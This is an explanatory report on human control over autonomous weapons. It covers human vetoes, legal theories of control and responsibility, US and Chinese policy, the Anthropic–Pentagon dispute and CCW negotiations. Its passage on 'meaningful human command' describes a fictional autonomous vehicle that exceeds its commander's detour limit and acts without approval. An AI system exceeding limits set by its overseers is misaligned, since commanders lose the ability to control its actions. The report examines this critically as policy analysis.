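Roff and Moyes also argue that a person must make a legal judgment about every attack, and that a weapon must not move from one attack to the next without a new order. But one attack can include several targets, and there is no rule for how close together they must be. If an army sends 200 drones against vehicles in a valley, it could call this one attack and give a single order, or treat it as 200 attacks. Roff and Moyes worry that armies will define an attack more and more broadly, until one order covers too many places for the commander to foresee the results.

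### Sharkey's case against a veto

Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone requests authorisation to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still thinking. With one second left, the drone strikes and kills six civilians. Although the drone requests approval, it strikes if it gets no answer, so the operator has only a veto.

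This example shows why Sharkey finds a veto unacceptable. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Requiring approval fits this rule, but a veto reverses it, because the strike goes ahead even if the operator is still in doubt. The short time to veto, which Sharkey thinks worsens automation bias, also makes operators less likely to feel doubt.

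An army could answer this objection by ordering its operators to stop every attack they are unsure about. Designers could also let an operator stop the countdown with one key and then take as long as they need to decide. Either might have saved the six people in Trabucco's example. Neither would help if the operator were watching another screen or had lost the link to the drone, because it would still attack when the countdown ended. The presumption of civilian status matters less for weapons that shoot down mortar shells, although the Patriot shootdowns show that software can mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile.

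Sharkey also rejects approval as sufficient control when the software proposes a single target, because operators tend to accept the software's choice. He would allow them to choose from a list of targets only if they had time to deliberate about each one, and warns that a ranked list encourages them to pick the top entry. Ideally, a commander would know the target area at the time of the attack, notice any changes, take an active part, have time to consider whom the attack might harm, and be able to abort it quickly.

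These conditions would exclude much of what armed forces already do. The crew of a Phalanx gun, for example, has no time to deliberate. A government that accepts Sharkey's standard must therefore either give up such guns or make an exception for them.

### Matching the level of control to the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini, an international lawyer and a philosopher of science, propose exceptions of this kind. They think human control should prevent unlawful strikes when the machine fails, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. In their view, no single level of control suits every weapon. They find the Dutch government's approach, in which humans exercise control when planning an attack, too loose for a weapon that searches for targets among civilians, but they think a uniform strict rule would be needlessly restrictive for missile defences.

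They use Sharkey's five levels to write "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part sets the human role.

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| No agreed exception applies | A person selects the target, or chooses among several that the software suggests |
| The target is known and mapped in advance | Approval may be enough |
| The weapon looks for new targets in a well-understood setting, and a person confirms that no civilians are there | Approval |
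| The weapon defends a site or vehicle with people in it | A veto may be enough |
| The weapon loiters, learns or operates in a swarm | A strong reason to apply the default rule |
| Nobody can intervene after activation | Not meaningful human control |

Under these rules, a veto could be enough for Phalanx or Iron Dome, but not for a drone that hunts trucks. Intelligence also matters under the proposal because learned behaviour makes a weapon harder to predict, so it needs more human control.

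The exception for defence is too broad. Patriot batteries were defending people when they shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18, so a veto could have satisfied the rule in both cases. An armoured vehicle's protection system would also qualify, even though its crew has no time to stop a shot. The rule would be safer if it also required that civilian or friendly aircraft were unlikely to be nearby, or that the crew had enough time to use the veto.

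The approach also faces a political difficulty, because states would have to agree on every exception and the strict default would apply until they did. Countries that already rely on missile defences would be unlikely to accept a default that ruled out those defences, so they would probably insist on settling those exceptions first. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that the prospect of exceptions will make an agreement more attractive to these countries.

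### Control by people other than the operator

Ekelhof thinks the debate pays too much attention to the operator. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, she describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. The pilot carries satellite-guided bombs and cannot see the target. Once close enough, the pilot presses a switch when the aircraft's computer indicates the best moment. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or assesses whether the attack is legal.

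A pilot's approval of a strike looks uncomfortably like pressing a fire button when a light comes on, because other people have already made most of the important decisions. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes NATO's six-phase targeting process. Before it starts, political leaders set objectives and approve broad sets of targets. A commander turns the objectives into military tasks, staff analyse, check and prioritise possible targets, and specialists then match weapons to them. Ekelhof, who spoke to more than 50 practitioners, reports that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90% of the targeting work. She concludes that control is spread across many people and that the operator's last action is only one part of it.

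Trabucco reaches a similar conclusion about her imaginary Reaper. She would examine what the operator could have done, but also the roles of the designers and of the planner who let the drone strike by itself in remote areas. She thinks that supervision alone is unlikely to be meaningful control, but that requiring approval for each strike defeats the purpose of an autonomous weapon.

Some lawyers go further and argue that earlier decisions can be enough. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) concludes that in many situations armed forces may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, if people follow steps like NATO's and decide when and how to use the weapons. ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control*, another blog post, argues that activating such a weapon is still a human decision to launch an attack. But that decision may become broader, more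 like setting a policy than choosing a target.

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* takes the opposite view, that people should control individual attacks and not just overall operations. Ekelhof's own example helps show why. The F-16 pilot never sees the compound, but other people have examined it and judged it a lawful target. When a V2U drone finds a truck, nobody has examined that truck at any stage. Spreading control across many people can replace the operator's judgment only if at least one of them has judged the specific target, or knows the area well enough to be sure that everything the weapon might attack there is a lawful target.

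### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a theory of control that does not depend on when a person acts. They adapt an account of moral responsibility in which people control their actions if the process behind them responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe phobia may fail this test, because they may see a good reason to go outside and still be unable to.

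Their first condition for autonomous systems, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. If children were at the target, for example, the system should detect them and hold its fire, and it should not report children who are not there. Good test results do not prove that a system meets this condition. One image classifier appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

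The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A general who signs an order without understanding the drone does not meet this condition, and neither does a programmer who fully understands the drone but thinks someone else is responsible for its use.

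A veto can help a weapon meet the tracking condition. If a drone cannot recognise children but its operator can, the two together respond to the children's presence, as long as the operator has time to stop the attack. But a veto is not strictly necessary, because the machine might respond correctly by itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the view that a person must always decide shortly before each attack. They do think, however, that the systems of 2018 would fail their test if allowed to start attacks unsupervised in unpredictable surroundings.

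The theory is hard to apply to a real weapon because it depends on how the system would behave in many situations that have not happened, and testers can try only a small share of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must decide how reliable the tracking must be, but they do not say what the threshold should be. Meeting both conditions does not make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to kill civilians may have full control over it and be fully to blame.

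### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing control with command. They build on "mission command", in which a commander explains what to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how. The Prussian army developed this approach in the nineteenth century, and NATO has adopted it. Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant supervision fails when the enemy jams the communications link, and gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. They credit the phrase "meaningful human command" to an earlier proposal by Devitt, who likened the instructions a commander gives a machine in advance to those patients leave for their future medical care.

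In one fictional example, an unarmed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses a partly hidden one and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it afterwards.

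Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show. That is reasonable for an ambulance, because waiting could kill the patient and a longer journey does little harm to anyone else. An armed drone that exceeded its limits in the same way might attack outside its permitted area, and later approval could not reverse any deaths. A commander could instead let a weapon use initiative in choosing its route but not its targets.

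The comparison with human subordinates also has limits. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the main principles of mission command, does not apply to machines. A lieutenant can recognise that an order no longer makes sense for reasons the commander never mentioned, whereas a machine may do so only if its designers or training prepared it for such a case.

### When requiring a veto could be harmful

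Armed forces have several reasons to resist a rule that every autonomous weapon must have a human veto. In missile defence, a veto alone causes little delay, since the gun fires on time unless someone stops it. But a rule that people must be able to use the veto would delay firing to give them time to decide. When many missiles arrive together, even a short delay could let some through and kill the crew.

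A law that required a working veto throughout an attack would force drones to abort whenever their links were jammed. Links also fail without jamming. Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), notes that the remote control of Russia's Uran-9, a ground combat robot, frequently malfunctioned in Syria. Zamani adds that some munitions cannot return once activated. A strict rule that people must be able to interrupt a weapon would therefore forbid many missiles that states have used for decades.

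A veto can also do harm if the machine makes better decisions than its operator, because the operator may then stop more good strikes than bad ones.

The United States objects to the word "control", arguing that a focus on it "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges". According to the Lieber Institute article, the US holds that no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation and that computers may perform some functions better than people. The choice of word affects which weapons a standard would permit. A pilot who fires a fire-and-forget missile has used judgment but cannot control the missile afterwards, so a standard based on judgment easily permits such missiles. It might also permit a drone that searches a town for hours after a commander has made one careful decision to launch it.

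One reply to the argument from speed is that fast weapons can escalate a conflict before people can talk. Suppose two hostile countries put automatic guns along their border, and each gun returns fire after two seconds. If one mistakes a flare for a shot, the guns could fire 150 times between them in the five minutes it takes officers to telephone each other. Neither country gains from the speed, because the other has it too. An operator could not veto the first shot but could still stop the exchange before it grew into a battle. This is a good reason to require a way to halt a weapon even where nobody can review each shot.

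Another reply is that an attacker can usually wait. A ship's crew cannot postpone an incoming missile, but an army that loses contact with its drones can often call off the attack and try again later. It may lose drones or miss an opportunity, and sometimes its own soldiers will die as a result. But if the drones continue without a link, people living near the target bear much of the risk. The military case against requiring a veto is therefore strongest for weapons that shoot down missiles and weakest for drones that search for targets among civilians.

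The case for letting a weapon continue without a communications link is stronger if a person has already judged the target. Article 36 warned in 2013 that claims of better technology could lead armies to let weapons operate alone over ever wider areas and for ever longer periods. Drones that search for their own targets when jammed are an example of the change it feared.

### The responsibility gap

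If an autonomous weapon wrongly kills someone, it may be unclear who is to blame. In a 2007 article, the philosopher Robert Sparrow considered the programmers, the commander and the machine itself. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, and they cannot foresee everything a learning system will do. The commander ordered the weapon into battle but did not choose that victim. The machine chose the victim, but punishing it would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

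Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a gap, because a chain of people always leads to the decision to use the weapon. That is true, but it may not be enough to convict any of them, since a conviction usually requires proof of what a particular person knew or intended. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that everyone in the chain could plead that they played a limited part and could not have predicted the weapon's behaviour.

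Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this might happen without bad intentions. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them. The commanders accept responsibility for using the weapon but overestimate what it can do, so nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its effects. Better training could close this gap without adding a veto.

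A commander who knowingly releases an unpredictable weapon in a town could be blamed for taking that risk, even if they did not choose the victim. Lawyers disagree about whether this would be a crime. Amoroso and Tamburrini include recklessness among the mental states that can support a conviction, while Roff and Moyes write that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities. Roff has suggested treating advanced weapons like the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler who failed to train or look after the animal properly could be guilty of neglecting their duty.

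An operator with a veto gives investigators someone to question, but does not settle who is to blame. If the operator clearly saw children, had a minute to act and did nothing, they bear serious responsibility for the deaths. If they had two seconds, or the drone showed them only a label reading "military vehicle", most of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed the weapon or organised the work. If they tried to veto the strike but jamming blocked the command, they did what they could.

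Even in the clearest of these cases, the operator is responsible for failing to prevent the strike, not for choosing its target. The law generally punishes a failure to act only if the person had a duty to act. An army that relies on vetoes should therefore tell its operators exactly which attacks they must stop and give them the time and information to do so, or the veto will mainly create someone to blame.

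### The dignity argument

Some people object to autonomous weapons because they think it is wrong for a machine to determine whether a person lives or dies, even if the machine makes no mistakes and someone always takes responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven name the Holy See among those who hold this view. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argues that even enemies in war owe each other a minimal form of respect, which requires one person to recognise another as a person when deciding to kill them, something a machine cannot do.

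Many people seem to share at least some of this discomfort. Article 36 cites a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 55% opposed autonomous weapons, with the strongest opposition among active-duty troops. But respondents may have worried about errors rather than dignity, and the survey predates the drones now in use.

The main difficulty is that people already kill each other impersonally. A gunner who shells a set of map coordinates does not consider each soldier there, and the F-16 pilot in the clouds sees nobody. If respect required attention to each victim, it would rule out most artillery. A defender of the argument can answer that someone at least decided to attack that position, knowing there were people in it, whereas the person who launches a drone that finds its own targets may not know whether it will attack anyone.

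The argument also applies only to attacks that may kill people. It is not a reason to require a veto when a gun shoots down a missile, so it fits well with rules that are stricter for weapons that attack people than for those that attack only equipment.

A veto only partly answers the dignity objection. An operator who studies the picture, concludes that the man in it is an enemy fighter and lets the strike continue has arguably decided that he should die. But the weapon also fires if the operator is reading a message when the countdown ends and has decided nothing, so a veto does not show that anyone made a decision. The designers could require the operator to confirm, before the weapon fires, that they have looked and agree, but that would replace the veto with an approval requirement.

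## What do national military rules and AI suppliers require?

The most detailed public rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), which does not require a human veto in every case. This policy binds the armed forces, but the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### What the American directive requires

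The directive's central rule requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper called this a flexible term whose meaning could differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch a drone, so a weapon that nobody can stop after launch may still comply.

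Department of Defense policy also does not ban autonomous weapons that operators cannot override, though most of them need approval from senior officials.

Two of the directive's provisions come close to requiring a veto. Operators must have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. The directive also incorporates the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". But neither provision specifies how quickly people must be able to act, or whether they must be able to do so after launch. An army that cannot stop a drone in flight might still claim to comply because it can ground the others after one hits the wrong target.

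Another rule requires testing to give enough confidence that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get new input from an operator before continuing.

Suppose a drone is authorized to search a valley for missile launchers for 30 minutes, and jamming cuts its link after ten. It may search for the remaining 20 minutes, then must stop because it cannot receive new instructions. But if it mistakes a milk tanker for a launcher after 15 minutes, it is still within its time and area limits, and its software detects no error. The rule therefore works well for keeping a drone within its limits but poorly for preventing attacks on misidentified targets.

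### Lost communications

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense policy required designers to consider what a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would do if its communications failed. The weapon could still finish an attack on a target that an authorised operator had already selected, but it could not select and engage a new one.

The 2023 version has no such sentence. Its absence may matter less than it seems, because a semi-autonomous weapon is still defined as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, with or without a communications link. It also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but it says this does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by "never engaging targets".

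Neither version requires an autonomous weapon to stop when it loses its link to its operator. Since 2012, American policy has therefore allowed a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own when jammed, as long as senior officials approve it.

### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before the forces receive it. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before it enters service, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially from those the officials approved. It is unclear how many small software updates would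 add up to a substantial difference.

Supervised weapons are exempt if they attack only equipment and defend a base or a crewed vehicle against very fast or very numerous attacks. The 2023 version extended the exemption to supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even though a missile that got through would kill no crew.

| Weapon | Can an operator stop it? | Does it need senior review? |
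|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget missile aimed at a chosen target | No | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Yes, if there is time | No |
| Supervised drone that hunts trucks | Yes, while the link works | Yes |
| Drone that hunts trucks without a link | No | Yes |
| Land mine | No | No, because the directive excludes mines |

Whether a weapon needs the review therefore depends mostly on who selects the target and what the weapon is for. A human veto exempts a weapon from the review only if the weapon is defensive.

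There is little public evidence of how strictly officials apply these rules. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or the department had waived it, which the deputy secretary can do for urgent military need. Congress has since required the department to report annually on which autonomous weapons it approves and to give notice of any waiver.

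### American changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated version was public by early December. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the first fixed revision cycle for the directive, although the 2012 version already had to be reissued, cancelled or certified as current within five years. CSIS also wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole chain of software that leads to a strike, including a language model at headquarters that puts a building on a target list.

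The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires military AI to be "controllable" but does not call for a human veto. It defines "controllable" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed", which could include either stopping a strike or repairing the software after one.

Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks (Gallego, 2026). Gallego also asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, and warned that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with a hastily fielded weapon. An allied country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces.

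The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, NDTV's copy of a report by Bloomberg, which reviewed the document. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It predicts a change to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. Human monitoring would replace approval with a veto, which complete autonomy would then remove. The doctrine says this raises serious moral and legal problems and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

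Pentagon officials describe the rules as stricter than they are. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one said that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such statement, and CSIS had corrected a similar claim before the 2023 revision. Another official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That could be true of its current AI tools, since the automatic modes on Aegis and Phalanx follow rules that people wrote.

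Congress may add a firmer requirement. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. The draft would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene in or end their operation, and have a fail-safe that enables manual control. The weapons would also have to record how they selected their targets, and the Pentagon would keep a database of failures and near misses. The draft forbids using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

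This is the closest of the American proposals to a general veto requirement. Its strength would depend largely on how officials read "methods for intervention", because a stop command that works only before launch might count. In its version, the House committee leaves far more to the Pentagon, asking it to update its own directive. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, whose prospects were uncertain.

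The existing rules also need people to carry them out. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials running ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. An operator can hardly veto the actions of a system that nobody monitors. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and the office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten posts. The sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

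The Pentagon is trying to field autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon has approved a mission for it that stresses rapid production and low cost.

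### China's five criteria

In a 2018 position paper for the UN talks, China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapon systems. A 2022 paper used almost the same list to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The table applies the list to a land mine and to the Russian V2U drones found without modems in late 2025.

| Criterion | Meaning | Land mine | V2U without a modem |
|---|---|---|---|
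| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control during the whole task | Yes | Probably |
| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims whatever the conditions, situation or target | Yes | Probably not, since it looks for certain kinds of target |
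| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | No sign of this |

Neither weapon meets all five criteria. Critics, including the China analyst Elsa Kania, have therefore argued that the definition is too narrow to restrict much. An army would have little use for a weapon that met every criterion, because it could not aim the weapon, stop it or predict what it would become. IHL also already prohibits attacks with indiscriminate weapons.

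The criteria make sense as a definition only if a weapon must meet several of them together. If any single one were enough, lethality alone would make every bomb unacceptable. China could reply that a weapon need not meet all of them, but the papers do not specify a smaller combination that would be enough.

A manufacturer could easily avoid the criterion on termination by fitting a radio receiver that accepts a stop command, even if jamming would usually block the command. The criterion on evolution covers only weapons that learn during use. It therefore misses the software in current drones, which is trained beforehand and stays fixed during flight but can still behave in ways its users don't expect.

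Still, China's list combines the two features that make a missing veto most worrying: nobody can stop the weapon, and its behaviour may exceed what people expect. The 2022 paper sets a much stricter standard for acceptable weapons, which people must be able to suspend at any time. Under these definitions, the V2U would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and the same is true of fire-and-forget missiles, which many armed forces, including China's, already use.

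These papers are diplomatic positions, not orders to Chinese troops. China has no known public equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot check what its commanders must do before they release a swarm.

### The Political Declaration and allied policies

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 governments have endorsed the version it published that November, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is not legally binding, but it calls for safeguards against failures in military AI, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to respond to unintended behavior, for example by disengaging or deactivating the system.

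This closely follows the Pentagon's own AI principle and has the same weaknesses. Disengagement is an example of a safeguard, not a fixed requirement, and disengaging a system depends on someone recognising the unintended behaviour.

American allies use similarly flexible language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and that related guidance describes meaningful human control as coming through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate levels of judgment and care, and clear human responsibility. The word "appropriate" lets each government adjust the human role to the weapon, as Amoroso and Tamburrini recommend. But they also specified the level of control for each kind of mission. Without such a list, an outsider cannot easily show that a government has broken its own policy.

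### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI supplier, became the most prominent American dispute about autonomous weapons. Liang reports that on 9 January, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The military was already using Anthropic's model Claude, and the company refused to drop contract terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

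The company objected to the weapons mainly because of reliability. In a statement in February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but argued that the best AI models of the time were not reliable enough to run them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. This objection is narrower than Sparrow's or the Holy See's because it could stop applying as models improve. Whether models have become reliable enough is also hard to establish by testing, which can easily miss rare failures.

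It was also unclear what Anthropic's restriction covered. Just Security attributes part of the wider confusion to the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely. A person who can veto a weapon's actions is still on the loop, so the restriction might not have covered such a weapon.

According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Hegseth replied that Anthropic must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The government argued that commanders, who answer to elected leaders, should decide how to fight, and that a private company should not be able to limit them. Anthropic sued after Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect national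 security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries.

The government had relied on two different laws, so two courts considered the designations. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

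The government's concern is reasonable for a system that troops already depend on. If a company changed or withdrew the model behind a missile defence during an attack, people could die. That concern is a weaker reason to punish a company for limits it states before signing, because the military can then buy a different model. Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

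### A supplier's refusal and an operator's veto

A supplier's refusal works very differently from an operator's veto, though news coverage of the dispute often treats a supplier's restrictions as a kind of veto over the military. For instance, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) describes Trump's June order as banning suppliers from "pulling the plug".

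A supplier refuses a whole category of uses, usually months before any attack and without knowing the particular target, whereas an operator stops one strike within seconds or minutes because of something about that target. If Anthropic refuses to let Claude control a swarm, the army may use another company's model and still have no way to recall the swarm. A supplier could also accept every lawful use and deliver a drone with an abort button that works very well.

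The June order restricts only suppliers. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The order doesn't stop the Pentagon from giving its own operators a veto. It could also protect that veto from supplier interference, if the operators need the supplier's software to monitor an attack or call it off.

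However, denying the supplier its own switch can delay the response to a dangerous fault. The supplier may be the first to discover the fault, for example because another customer reports it. Suppose a company learns that its latest update makes drones mistake ambulances for army trucks. With its own switch, it could disable the update at once. If it has to find the right official and wait an hour for permission, a fleet making ten strikes a minute could make 600 strikes in the meantime, if it had enough munitions. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by keeping an officer on duty who can halt a system as soon as its supplier reports a dangerous fault.

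### Other suppliers' terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in late February 2026, at the height of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and published some of the wording. The agreement allows all lawful uses, but bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That condition makes the clause much weaker than Anthropic's similar-sounding restriction. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, which does not always include control after launch, so the clause may rule out little that the Pentagon's own policy allows. It could also become weaker if the Pentagon loosens the directive.

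OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons themselves, and that this would keep them out of fully autonomous weapons. This is a useful practical limit because a jammed drone cannot reach a distant server. But a cloud model could still choose targets and pass them to simpler software on the drones before launch, much as Scout AI's large model passed instructions to smaller ones in its demonstration. Keeping the model in the cloud would not in itself let anyone call off the drones.

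From 2018, Google's published principles ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. The company dropped that pledge in February 2025 and now promises appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama models prohibits military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Neither company promises in its published terms that a person will be able to stop a strike.

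Such terms also bind only customers who accept them and whom the supplier can identify. The V2U drone reportedly uses YOLOv5, which anyone can download under an open-source licence that does not restrict what it is used for. Russian drones have also carried Nvidia computers despite American export controls. In these cases, the supplier has no contract to cancel or model to withdraw, and usually learns how its product was used only after someone examines the wreckage.

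## What have states agreed internationally about stopping autonomous weapons?

No treaty requires every autonomous weapon to have a human veto. States have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, but its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule. In 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text and gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument. The closest existing rule to a veto requirement is the duty under international humanitarian law to stop attacks that turn out to be unlawful.

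### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) lists the precautions that attackers must take. Before an attack, the people planning it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians low. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

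An operator who has a veto must therefore use it in these cases. If a drone is diving on a truck and its operator sees that the truck is an ambulance, the law requires the operator to stop the dive. It is much less clear that the law requires operators to have a veto.

The duty to cancel an attack begins when a problem "becomes apparent", but no one can see a problem if the drone sends no picture. On its own, this rule would give armies a reason to use weapons that send back no information. The duties that apply before launch partly prevent this. A commander who will learn nothing more after launch has to be confident that the target is lawful and will stay lawful until the weapon arrives. If a recallable weapon is available and would spare civilians, the commander may have to choose it.

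How confident a commander can be depends largely on time. Suppose civilian vehicles enter a target area at random, once every five hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is:

*1 − e^(−t/5)*

The chance is about 0.7% for a missile that flies for two minutes and about 39% for a drone that searches for two and a half hours. A commander could reasonably fire the missile without being able to recall it, but launching the drone on the same information would be hard to defend unless the drone could reliably recognise civilian vehicles.

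States have long accepted weapons that nobody can recall. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack applies only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. The Red Cross considers the duty part of customary law, which binds states outside the protocol, such as the United States. The customary rule requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack.

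An army could abuse this by buying weapons without radios and then claiming that it could not recall them. Russia's V2U drones had modems in mid-2025 but none by the autumn, so fitting one was evidently practical, although Russia could answer that Ukrainian jamming would have made it useless. The safer reading is that feasibility also matters when an army chooses its weapon. Under that reading, a weapon without an abort function could comply with international humanitarian law on a short flight towards a warship in open sea, but probably not while searching a town for hours.

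The duty can still matter when nobody can recall the weapons already in the air. If an army launches drones in batches and learns that the first batch hit buses, it must hold back the rest.

### The December 2025 draft

From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) tried to agree on the elements of a possible instrument. The 18 December 2025 version of its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) lists measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. One is to make sure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar automatic mechanisms.

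The words "and/or" make a human stop command optional, because an automatic mechanism is enough by itself.

| Drone | Does it meet the December wording? | Can a person stop a strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Has a stop command but no timer | Yes | Yes, while the link works |
| Has no link but destroys itself after an hour | Yes | No |
| Has both | Yes | Yes, while the link works |
| Has neither | No | No |

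A self-destruct timer does not protect a bus that the drone misidentifies as a tank ten minutes after launch. Even the first option is weaker than a veto over each strike, because the draft does not specify who must be able to deactivate the weapon, how quickly, or whether this must be possible while the weapon is in flight.
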